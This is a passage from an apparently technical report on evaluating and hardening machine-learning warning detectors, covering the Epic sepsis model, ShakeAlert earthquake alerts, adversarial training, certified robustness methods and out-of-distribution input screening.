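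The noise test measures sensitivity to a dim or grainy picture, which is useful to know for cameras on remote mountains. It is less informative about the other faults Ide and Yang mention, such as rain marks on the lens and data lost in transmission, because these usually leave smears or gaps instead of an even grain. Despite the paper's title, the test does not measure adversarial robustness in the usual sense, because WARP draws its noise at random and does not search for the most damaging change. As in the earlier linear example, a model could pass such a test and still fail against a much smaller deliberate change.

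The cloud test is closer to a search because it tries every position on a grid. An attacker who could choose the position would fool the transformer on 5.5% of the pictures, about 600 times the rate for a position picked at random. But that rate is the worst case for only one cloud image at one size, and an attacker would have far more options.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software stores the medical records of many American hospitals, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis using a weighted sum of items from their records. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

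Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this first version at the University of Michigan on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). According to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5, and caught 33% of cases with a precision of 12%. These figures imply that it flagged about 7,000 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 183 of the sepsis cases it flagged were ones in which doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

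A precision of 12% means about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis, but Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported that clinicians who followed the alerts would have to evaluate 109. The model computed a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient could set off many alerts. The workload depends on whether staff assess each patient once or respond to every alert, so a requirement should specify whether it counts patients or alerts.

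Part of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. One of the Michigan researchers considered billing codes imprecise but said Epic had not made an error in its analysis. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on those orders can score well and still warn too late to help. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the first version gave areas under the ROC curve from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

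Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it further on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after the switch to the new version. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

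| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters without sepsis that raised an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. At the same catch rate, the first version's precision ranged from 7% to 14%. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

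MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, had the best curve of the four but a lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. At Oregon's base rate, the same performance would have given a precision of about 50%. The base rate doesn't explain all the differences between sites, because it wouldn't change the share of patients without sepsis who set off an alert, and that share was four times as high in Michigan as at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during their stay. Sepsis that develops during a stay was more common in Michigan and Oregon, whose hospitals take more complicated cases. The thresholds are hard to compare directly, since each site had trained its own copy of the model, but they show that a hospital can't simply use another's threshold.

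The 60% catch rate leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores varied too much. This excluded 30% of the sepsis encounters in Michigan. If those encounters count as misses, the catch rate there falls from 60% to about 42%.

The study also shows that silent running can be difficult in practice. After the switch, the new version triggered the alerts and the old one ran silently. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. This may have favoured the new version, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders, which made it more likely to be counted as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, which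 suggests the effect was small.

### Large earthquakes and faulty stations

ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system of the American West Coast, passed its tests and then performed poorly in its first large earthquakes. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developers had assembled the test records before the network expanded and had measured success mainly on small and moderate earthquakes, which are by far the most common. Tuning the system against these records reduced false alerts to a very low rate, and public alerts began in 2019.

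In July 2019, earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest in southern California. No strongly shaken place with a usable record could have had significant warning of the smaller earthquake. For the larger one, 25% to 30% of strongly shaken places could have had about five to ten seconds of warning, but those with the most violent shaking could have had no useful warning. Data links also failed, but even with perfect links the warning system could not have reported a magnitude of 7.1, because it gave too much weight to an algorithm that uses only the first four or five seconds of waves at each station.

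That algorithm follows fixed rules rather than learning from data, but tuning any system on a collection without large earthquakes carries the same risk. ShakeAlert's developers have since added Japanese and simulated earthquakes to the tests and now reward long warnings where the shaking is strong. They also made the magnitude estimate grow faster in large earthquakes, but this made the initial estimates for many smaller ones too high. In May 2023, the system initially put an earthquake near Prattville at magnitude 6.4, then lowered this to 5.5 within five seconds. To limit such errors, it now sends no alerts beyond 100 kilometres during the first five seconds, and McGuire and colleagues report that this spared Sacramento an unnecessary alert.

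The new version still performs poorly at the edge of its network. In December 2024, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino, where few stations are nearby. According to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, the first magnitude estimate came 15 seconds after the earthquake began and was only 5.6.

Meier, Ross and colleagues trained networks to separate earthquake waves from noise in three seconds of data (*Reliable Real-Time Signal/Noise Discrimination with Deep and Shallow Machine Learning Classifiers*, 2018). On held-back records, the networks caught 99.3% of the earthquake signals with a precision of 99.5%. Most of the remaining errors involved distant earthquakes or wrongly labelled records. The precision figure applies only to the mixture of signals and noise in that collection, and a live station records far more noise. *Implementation of a Machine Learning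 Classifier* (Lux, Henson and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of ShakeAlert's fastest algorithm that includes a classifier from the same group. It has been running on live data since April 2023 to test how it performs outside the laboratory.

The false alert for Nevada in December 2025 had a different cause. In a preliminary account, USGS traced it to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth malfunctioned, and a fifth picked up city noise. The software's safeguards did not stop the alert. The AI Incident Database lists the event as *USGS ShakeAlert System Reportedly Generated False Earthquake Alert Affecting Nevada and California*, but USGS did not mention a learned component in its account.

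ShakeAlert usually needs at least four stations for a first detection, but in one common-cause failure, a single communications fault affected three at once. Simulated-degradation tests that disable one sensor at a time would miss this weakness, so testers should also simulate the failure of a shared link.

### Too few events to test on

Some conditions are so rare that no test covers them well. If a detector catches all of ten test events, its true catch rate could still be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. To demonstrate a catch rate of at least 99%, it would have to catch about 300 events in a row. If such an event happens once in ten years, collecting that many would take about 3,000 years.

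Builders therefore use old, borrowed or simulated events. In *Improving Detections by Reducing Problematic Triggers*, Lux, Henson and colleagues (2025) write that ShakeAlert's historical test records come mainly from earthquakes that were old, foreign or outside the network. Different stations recorded them, so replaying them doesn't show accurately how the present system would perform. Today's network has also never recorded a large earthquake on the Hayward Fault, near San Francisco, which is an obvious concern. Lux and colleagues replayed five simulated magnitude 7 ruptures of that fault through the fastest algorithm. Simulations can match the present stations exactly, but all five came from the same framework, so an error in its physics could affect all of them.

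Even when a detector is in service, its misses may never enter the records. The sepsis study counted patients as septic only if they had received cultures and antibiotics. If clinicians and the model both missed a patient's sepsis, the study counted the lack of an alert as correct. Reviewers can look for misses by checking a random sample of cases that raised no alarm, but this works poorly for rare events. Suppose one picture in 10,000 shows smoke and a detector catches only half of the fires. Someone who reviewed 10,000 pictures that raised no alarm would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one miss. If the detector caught 99% of fires, the chance would be 1%.

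A separate record of events is more efficient. Maps of burnt land will eventually show most of the fires the cameras missed, and doctors can review the charts of patients who died. For a new method of network intrusion, there may be no separate record until the damage becomes visible.

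## Training and certifying a detector to resist small changes

When a detector fails an attack test, its builder can retrain it on attacked inputs. This usually helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will resist attacks nobody has tried. The builder can also change how the detector computes its verdict, so that it can be proved to resist every change up to a stated size. Both methods require extra computation and usually make the detector less accurate on ordinary inputs.

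### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights (the model's internal numbers) that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the most harm the rules permit:

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the model with those weights, x for an example, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss.

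Developers can't find the worst change exactly, so they approximate it with a gradient attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual settings for CIFAR-10, where the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and add a small random change to each.
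2. Hold the weights fixed and run ten rounds of gradient step and projection to raise the loss, moving each value by 2 per round.
3. Hold the altered pictures fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them, using the original labels.
4. Go on to the next batch.

The search has to start again for every batch, because the weights have changed and pictures that fooled the model before may no longer do so. This makes a training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robustness also improves with more data. Because CIFAR-10 is small, Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

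Longer training can make a network less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network whose accuracy on attacked test pictures jumped after 100 passes through the data and then fell as training continued. A builder should hold back some examples, attack them at intervals during training, and keep the version of the network that does best on them.

### Results on standard pictures

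RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened image classifiers, tests its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. One ordinary network on the list correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.00% of attacked ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 hardened models from the ranking with undefended ones. The table shows the most robust model for each collection. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy on unaltered pictures across all the hardened models, relative to undefended models of the same or a similar architecture.

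| Pictures and limit on the change | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Average loss, all hardened models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 categories), 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

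The *Euclidean distance* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. Sources differ on which CIFAR-10 model leads. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 74% accuracy under attack. A well-known model from 2018 reached 44%.

A determined attacker might succeed more often than these figures suggest. RobustBench relies mainly on fixed attacks because adaptive ones take too long and can't be standardised. To keep its results accurate, it restricts the kinds of model it accepts. The protection also depends on the limit on the size of the change. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the accuracy of a small adversarially trained network under attack fell from 47% to 11%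 over the four sizes tested. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the ranking under several definitions of distance and reports finding failures that would be missed using only one.

Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on what share of inputs an attacker alters. RobustBench's ordinary network misclassifies 5.2% of unaltered images and all attacked ones, while the top hardened model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images and 24.7% of attacked ones. The hardened model therefore makes fewer errors overall if attackers have altered more than about 1.5% of the images. The best undefended model misclassifies only 0.5% of unaltered images, and if it also fails under every attack, the break-even point rises to about 7%.

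A warning system needs separate calculations of how hardening affects false alarms and misses. Nearly all inputs that contain no event are free of tampering, so hardening will probably add false alarms. But real events are rare, and an attacker may try to hide every one of them, so the same hardening could prevent most misses.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of ordinary accuracy is unavoidable. According to Bunzel's review, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is inherent in the problem. For example, a hypothetical smoke detector might add up 10,000 faint cues, each of which averages 0.02 when there is smoke and −0.02 when there is none, with random variation of about 1. The sum gives the right answer 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every cue by 0.04 in the wrong direction reduces this to 2.3%. A detector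 that relied instead on one strong cue that is right 95% of the time and unaffected by small changes would be much safer, but its ordinary accuracy would be 2.7 percentage points lower.

Others have argued that a better definition of robustness or better training could reconcile the two. Bartoldson and colleagues offer some support for changing the definition. In a small test, they estimated that people classify only about 90% of attacked pictures correctly, because the attack has altered the rest so much that the original label no longer fits. The benchmark counts a model as wrong if it reports what such a picture now looks like. They project that models' accuracy on attacked pictures will also level off near 90%. But even with unlimited data, present methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to reach that level, on the order of a billion times as many as their best model needed.

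The argument from faint cues shows that some kinds of data force a trade-off, but it does not show that smoke images or earthquake waves do. If every smoky picture differed from every smoke-free one by more than twice the attacker's limit, a detector could in principle classify both ordinary and attacked pictures perfectly, though nobody has found such a detector even for CIFAR-10.

Bunzel's results suggest that builders should expect to lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures for now. None of the 186 hardened models matched the best undefended one on these pictures. A few beat their own undefended counterparts, but by at most 0.4 points. For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a counterpart with a related architecture rather than the same one. When only exact matches are counted, the average loss under the per-value limits is about 8 points on CIFAR-10, 9 on ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100.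 The gap is narrowing, however. On average, hardened ImageNet models from 2019 labelled 63% of unaltered pictures correctly, while those from 2024 labelled 77% correctly.

### Radar, recordings and object detection

Developers can apply the same training procedure to any detector whose gradient they can compute, but they can't assume it will work as well. A limit of 8/255 per colour value has no obvious equivalent in a radar echo or a seismogram. Delaying an earthquake wave by a fraction of a second can change thousands of readings by a large amount without altering the wave's shape, so a limit on each reading would exclude this easy change. An object detector also has to find each object and draw a box around it, which gives an attacker more ways to cause an error.

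Training on altered inputs can also work outside photography. In RAND's radar experiment, retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors restored nearly all of its lost precision, but only against the type of reflector used in training. Magika, the model Gmail uses to identify file types, resisted changes up to about the number of bytes altered in its training examples.

Rare events make the data problem worse. Bartoldson and colleagues found that lower-quality synthetic pictures help less, and their generators were imitating ordinary objects such as cats and trucks. Ide and Yang had only 2,704 pictures to train their smoke detectors, and the Bezymianny volcano record contained five eruptions. A generator that learned from so few events would probably produce poor imitations.

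The choice of threat model may matter more than any of this. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an American research workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, says many robustness methods work in "narrow and artificial threat models". It points out that, in practice, pictures change because of rain, fog or people altering the scene.

### Randomised smoothing

A builder who wants a proof can use *randomised smoothing*. The software makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and takes the majority verdict. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this verdict can withstand. For a detector with two possible answers, no change with a Euclidean distance below

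R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer. Φ⁻¹(p) converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst case, the detector that would be easiest to fool. An attacker's change shifts all the noisy copies in one direction, and it moves the most copies over to the wrong answer when the boundary between the two answers is flat and perpendicular to the shift. In that case, a shift of length r leaves the winning answer with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. In the example, a shift of 0.5 leaves 91% of the copies with the winning answer, and a shift of 1.16 leaves 50%. Any other detector with the same p keeps at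 least as many, so the proof works for a network of any size or design.

p has to be estimated from a limited number of copies, so Cohen and colleagues used a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same answer, it takes 688 copies to establish that p is at least 0.99. To prove larger radii, they used 100,000 copies per picture, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. The Californian cameras together take about 121 photographs a second, so certifying all of them would need more than 13,000 such cards. A majority verdict from 100 copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds, which would need about 18 cards.

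*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast. It does this by treating the network as linear around each input, so a buyer would need to check that the guarantee still holds under this approximation.

Ordinary detectors perform poorly on noisy copies, so developers either train them on noise or clean each copy first. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, clean the copies with a diffusion model, the type of model GenCast uses. To obtain better certificates, they then use a form of adversarial training, in which they search for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and train the classifier on the results.

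| Euclidean distance | Correct and certified on ImageNet, 2019 | Correct and certified on ImageNet, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so each of their figures could be off by about nine percentage points. Accuracy also fell with the settings used for larger radii. Their classifier was right on 79% of unaltered pictures with the settings used for radii up to 1.5, and on 68% with the noisier settings used beyond that.

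### What a distance of 1.16 means for a sensor

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. An attacker who stays within a distance of 1.16 could change one value from 0 to 255, 100 values by 30, 1,000 values by 9, or every value by less than 1. Dimming a typical picture by 1% would exceed this limit, because it changes the picture by a distance of about 1.9. The detector would probably give the same answer for the dimmed picture, but the certificate does not guarantee it. The ImageNet limit in the RobustBench table, 4/255 per value, allows a total distance of about 6.

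For other sensors, the builder first has to put the readings on a common scale. Suppose a detector receives readings from 10,000 thermometers, each in units of its normal variation. A distance of 1.16 then covers a change of about a hundredth of a unit at every thermometer, or 1.16 units at a single one. Holding a lighter under one thermometer could easily exceed the single-thermometer limit.

The certificate guarantees only that the verdict stays the same. If the detector misses a fire in the original photograph, it will also miss it in every altered version within the radius. But the builder can compute a certificate for the picture the system actually receives, even if an attacker has altered it. If the received picture has a radius of 1.16 and the attacker changed it by less than that, the original would have produced the same verdict. An operator could therefore know that no change smaller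 than the radius had caused a particular alarm.

The system can raise the alarm when only 20% of the noisy copies show smoke, rather than a majority. If 99% of a smoky picture's copies show smoke, no change smaller than about 1.58 can then hide the fire, compared with 1.16 under majority voting. If 1% of an empty landscape's copies show smoke, the protection against a forced false alarm shrinks from 1.16 to about 0.74. The threshold lets the builder divide the protection between misses and false alarms according to how much harm each would do.

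An attacker can also try to prevent a verdict. Cohen and colleagues let the software abstain when the vote is too close, and they point out that a change slightly smaller than R can force it to abstain. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the software abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. A warning system should not treat an abstention as "no event", just as it should not when a scanner refuses or crashes.

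### Masking against patches

A printed patch changes a small area of the picture by a large amount, so a Euclidean certificate rarely covers it. *Certified masking* protects against patches up to a stated size, wherever they appear. In a picture 500 pixels wide and high, 36 overlapping square masks, each 125 pixels wide, are enough to ensure that at least one covers the whole of any patch up to 50 by 50 pixels.

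The software runs the detector on 36 copies of the photograph, each with a different mask blanking out part of it. If all the verdicts agree, the software accepts them. If one copy's verdict differs from the majority, the software keeps that copy's mask in place and adds each of the other masks in turn. It adopts the minority verdict if every doubly masked copy gives the same verdict, and otherwise returns the majority verdict. The result is provably correct if the detector would classify the original, unattacked photograph correctly under every mask and every pair of masks. The detector then always gives the right answer when a mask hides the patch, so adding that mask to a copy with a wrong minority verdict changes the verdict and the software rejects it. Checking the conditions takes 666 runs of the detector per photograph.

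This can work well against fabricated events. An empty landscape is still empty with parts blanked out, so a detector should be able to rule out any false alarm from a patch of the permitted size. It works much less well for small, early plumes. If a real plume fits under one mask, the copy with that mask shows no smoke, and adding more masks does not change that. The software then discards the plume as if it were a patch and misses the fire. Larger patches make this worse. Covering a patch 200 pixels wide with the same number of masks would require masks 250 pixels wide, two of which could blank out half the photograph.

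### Formal verification

*Formal verification* proves a property of a particular network by analysing its calculations. In many networks, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. An exact method has to consider both cases for every unit that a permitted change could switch from one to the other, so 30 such units can produce about a billion combinations. According to Cohen and colleagues, in 2019 no exact method had been shown to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (unit outputs), and networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn. The limit on size has probably risen since then, but *Science of Safe AI* still reported "serious scalability challenges" in 2025.

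Conservative methods handle larger networks by tracking only the range of each unit's output, which can make a safe network look unsafe. Suppose two units always have the same output, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks the two ranges separately allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. If the alarm threshold is 0.1, the method can't rule out a false alarm, even though the result never reaches the threshold.

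A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. These networks use a few readings such as distance and speed, so they are far smaller than an image model. A hospital risk score with a few dozen inputs might also be suitable. The buyer could ask for proof that a faster breathing rate never lowers the score if nothing else changes. A smoke detector is much harder to verify, partly because nobody can write down a formula for what smoke looks like.

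### Choosing a defence

These defences work best where attackers already have to keep their changes small for some other reason. This is true of weather data, because quality checks reject readings that differ too much from what the weather centre expects. The defences work less well against a malware author, who can often add as many bytes as needed, or a person at a stadium scanner, who can bring a type of weapon that was not in the training data.

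If a small-change attack is plausible and the builder can accept test results as evidence, adversarial training usually gives more protection than certification for the same loss of ordinary accuracy. It covers the kinds and sizes of change used in training, and perhaps somewhat more. Certification is better if the buyer requires a guarantee and can state the limit on changes as a distance or a patch size. Builders can also combine the two, as Hedayatnia and colleagues did.

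None of these methods protects against a new kind of object, a change larger than the limit, or a realistic false signal. If an attacker sends a radar the same echoes that a real aircraft would produce, "aircraft" is the correct output for that data, and a certificate would show only that changes within the limit would not remove the false alarm.

### Hardened models in service

It is not clear from public sources whether any operational warning model has been adversarially trained or certified as robust. Among the security systems described earlier, Gmail comes closest. Google's researchers tested adversarially trained versions of Magika, but Google adopted the secret-key defence instead.

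Imgrund and colleagues think adversarial training for weather forecasting is "likely prohibitively expensive" or would make the forecasts worse, but they did not test this. The concern about expense is plausible, since leading forecast models already take a great deal of computation to train, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 multiplied the computation for each training step by nine.

They also write that certifiably robust models are not yet available for weather forecasting. A rough calculation shows how much smoothing GenCast would need. Its input has about five million values, and the attack needed noise of about 0.08% of the background error. If that percentage describes the size of the noise at each value, the total Euclidean distance is about 1.8 standard deviations of the background error, which smoothing with σ = 0.8 and p = 0.99 would cover. If it describes the increase in total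 noise, the distance is about 90, far beyond any radius in the table.

The proof also covers random models such as GenCast, so each noisy copy of the input could be used to produce one forecast, which would be checked for whether it predicts a hurricane at a given city. At least 688 forecasts would have to agree. Imgrund and colleagues say a learned forecast takes under ten minutes on one computer, so a weather centre could run them in parallel. But adding independent noise of that size at every grid point would make the input unlike a real atmosphere, and the forecasts might no longer be accurate enough to use.

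Imgrund and colleagues recommend that developers at least test new weather models against attacks like theirs and make robustness a goal alongside accuracy. Even partial robustness could force an attacker to add more noise, which a statistical test would be more likely to detect.

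## Screening inputs before the detector's output is used

Even a hardened detector classifies every input, including images of things that were not in its training data. An input screen scores how unfamiliar or suspicious each input looks, and the system abstains if the score exceeds a set limit. Builders can usually add a screen to a model already in service.

### How a screen scores unfamiliarity

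The simplest screens use the detector's own output. A neural network computes a raw number for each class, such as "smoke" and "no smoke", and then converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 100%. The largest probability is called the *maximum class probability*. A screen can reject inputs for which this value is low, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs will produce low values. But unfamiliar inputs often produce high values too. A steam plume from the Geysers might get a 99% probability of smoke, so this screen would let it through.

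The conversion to probabilities also discards information. Suppose an ordinary photograph of smoke gets raw numbers of 8 for smoke and 2 for no smoke, while a picture from a faulty camera gets 1 and −5. The difference is 6 both times, so both pictures get a smoke probability of 99.75%. The *energy score* keeps the overall size of the numbers:

E(x) = −log [ Σ exp(z_c(x)) ]

Here z_c(x) is the raw number for class c, and the sum runs over all classes. The ordinary photograph has an energy of about −8 and the faulty one about −1, so a screen that rejects high energies can separate them. It would probably still fail to reject the steam, because anything with the visual features of smoke tends to produce a large raw number for smoke.

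Other screens use the network's inner layers, which turn a picture into a long list of intermediate values called *features*. The builder records the average μ_cj and the standard deviation σ_cj of each feature j over the training pictures of class c. The *distance in feature space* of a new input is then

d(x) = min over c of Σ (a_j(x) − μ_cj)² / σ_cj²

where a_j(x) is feature j of the new input and the sum runs over all features. This version checks each feature separately, so it misses inputs in which every feature is normal but the combination is not. More elaborate versions allow for how features vary together. No version can register a difference that the features don't capture, and a network trained to find smoke may never have learned anything that separates smoke from steam. These screens also depend on one particular network. As *GraphRectify* (2026) points out, replacing the network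 can change both the number of features and their distribution, so the builder then has to rebuild or adapt the screen.

A screen can also use *reconstruction error*. A second network learns to compress familiar inputs and rebuild them, and the score is the difference between an input and its rebuilt version. The network should do badly on inputs unlike its training data, but some unfamiliar inputs are easy to rebuild, such as the plain grey picture from a camera with a covered lens, which contains almost no detail.

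The last common score is *disagreement between models*. One version is 1 − q, where q is the probability a second model gives to the class the detector chose. If the detector reports smoke and the second model gives smoke a probability of 30%, the score is 0.7. This screen misses any mistake that both models make, and models trained on the same photographs tend to share mistakes. For example, if neither was trained on images of steam, both may report it as smoke.

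### Setting the limit by conformal calibration

A score of −1 or 0.7 doesn't tell the builder where to set the limit. *Conformal calibration* sets it from a sample of familiar inputs. Suppose the builder can tolerate rejecting 1% of them:

1. Collect 999 familiar inputs that played no part in training.
2. Compute the unfamiliarity score of each one and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Use the 990th smallest score as the limit.
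4. Reject any new input that scores above it.

A new familiar input brings the total to 1,000 scores. If the input is comparable to the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The screen rejects it only if its score is among the ten highest, which has a 10 in 1,000, or 1%, chance of happening. On average, the screen therefore rejects at most 1% of comparable familiar inputs. This guarantee holds for any score and any detector, even if the builder doesn't know how the scores are distributed.

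*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) also gives a lower bound on the rejection rate that holds when no two scores are equal. With 999 inputs, both bounds are exactly 1%. With 150, the rate could be as low as 0.66%. With fewer than 99, the guarantee holds only if nothing is ever rejected.

"On average" here means over repeated calibrations with different samples, but a builder normally calibrates only once. By the standard formula, nine out of ten samples of 999 inputs would give a true rejection rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that a rate above 1.5% is still quite possible with 1,600 inputs. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that all of the screen's decisions depend on the same calibration set, so an unlucky sample makes the screen too strict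 or too lenient for every later input.

Comparability is the harder condition to meet. If all 999 photographs date from spring, the guarantee doesn't cover autumn haze. If they are consecutive pictures from one camera, they may amount to only a few independent examples. The sample may also contain unfamiliar inputs, which makes the screen reject too little. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses this problem. If 20 of the 999 pictures came from a camera with a dirty lens and had the highest scores, the limit would be one of their scores, and about half of all similar dirty pictures would pass. An attacker who could add pictures to the sample could raise the limit in the same way.

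Even when every condition holds, the guarantee applies only to familiar inputs and does not ensure that the screen catches unfamiliar inputs or attacks. A screen that gave each picture a random score would meet the guarantee but reject only 1% of attacks, the same rate as for all other inputs.

Limiting rejections to 1% of pictures doesn't guarantee that the rejected pictures are a fair sample. If one picture in 10,000 shows smoke, a screen could reject every picture of smoke and stay well within the limit. A builder can prevent this by calibrating the screen separately on pictures of smoke, but a 1% limit requires at least 99 of them. With the five eruptions in the Bezymianny record, the lowest limit that allows any rejections is one in six.

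A rate of 1% is also very high for a busy network. The Californian cameras take about ten million photographs a day, so the screen would reject about 105,000 of them. A limit of one in 100,000 would cut the daily rejections to about 105, but setting it would require 99,999 familiar pictures.

### Unfamiliar inputs close to the training data and far from it

Researchers usually test screens with OpenOOD, a public collection of benchmarks that divides unfamiliar inputs into *near* and *far*. Near inputs show new kinds of object in a style similar to the training data, while far inputs differ in style as well. For a detector trained on CIFAR-10, the pictures in CIFAR-100 are near and handwritten digits are far.

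*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a screen based on a model trained on both pictures and text. The table gives the share of unfamiliar pictures that the screen accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A screen that accepted pictures at random would accept 95% of both kinds.

| Familiar pictures | Near pictures accepted | Far pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
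| ImageNet | 60.9% (a hand-picked set of hard cases) | 18.2% (surface textures) |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% (CIFAR-10) | 0.01% (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.3% (CIFAR-100) | 0.00% (handwritten digits) |

The unfamiliar inputs that worry builders of warning systems mostly resemble familiar ones. For example, steam resembles smoke, and a new missile resembles older missiles. Screens are much better at detecting inputs that differ greatly from familiar ones, such as the signal from a loose cable.

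The ImageNet row exaggerates the contrast. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), OpenOOD's designers split the unfamiliar pictures for ImageNet by how hard they were to detect rather than strictly by meaning, so the near pictures there are harder to detect partly by definition.

No screening method is best at everything. *RankOOD* (2025) compares 34 methods, including a new one. On average, the new method came second on near inputs and third on far ones. In its best near result, on a reduced version of ImageNet, it beat the next-best method by half a percentage point of *AUROC*. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which here equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one.

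A screen that does well on far inputs may do badly on near ones, and vice versa. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) found this in a marine-monitoring test where the far inputs included air bubbles and particles. One feature-based method was excellent on far inputs but weak on near ones, while the energy score and two related methods were better on near ones. A builder who expects both loose cables and new kinds of event may therefore need two screens. If each is calibrated to reject 1% of inputs, together they could reject 2%, so each would need a stricter limit to keep the total at 1%.

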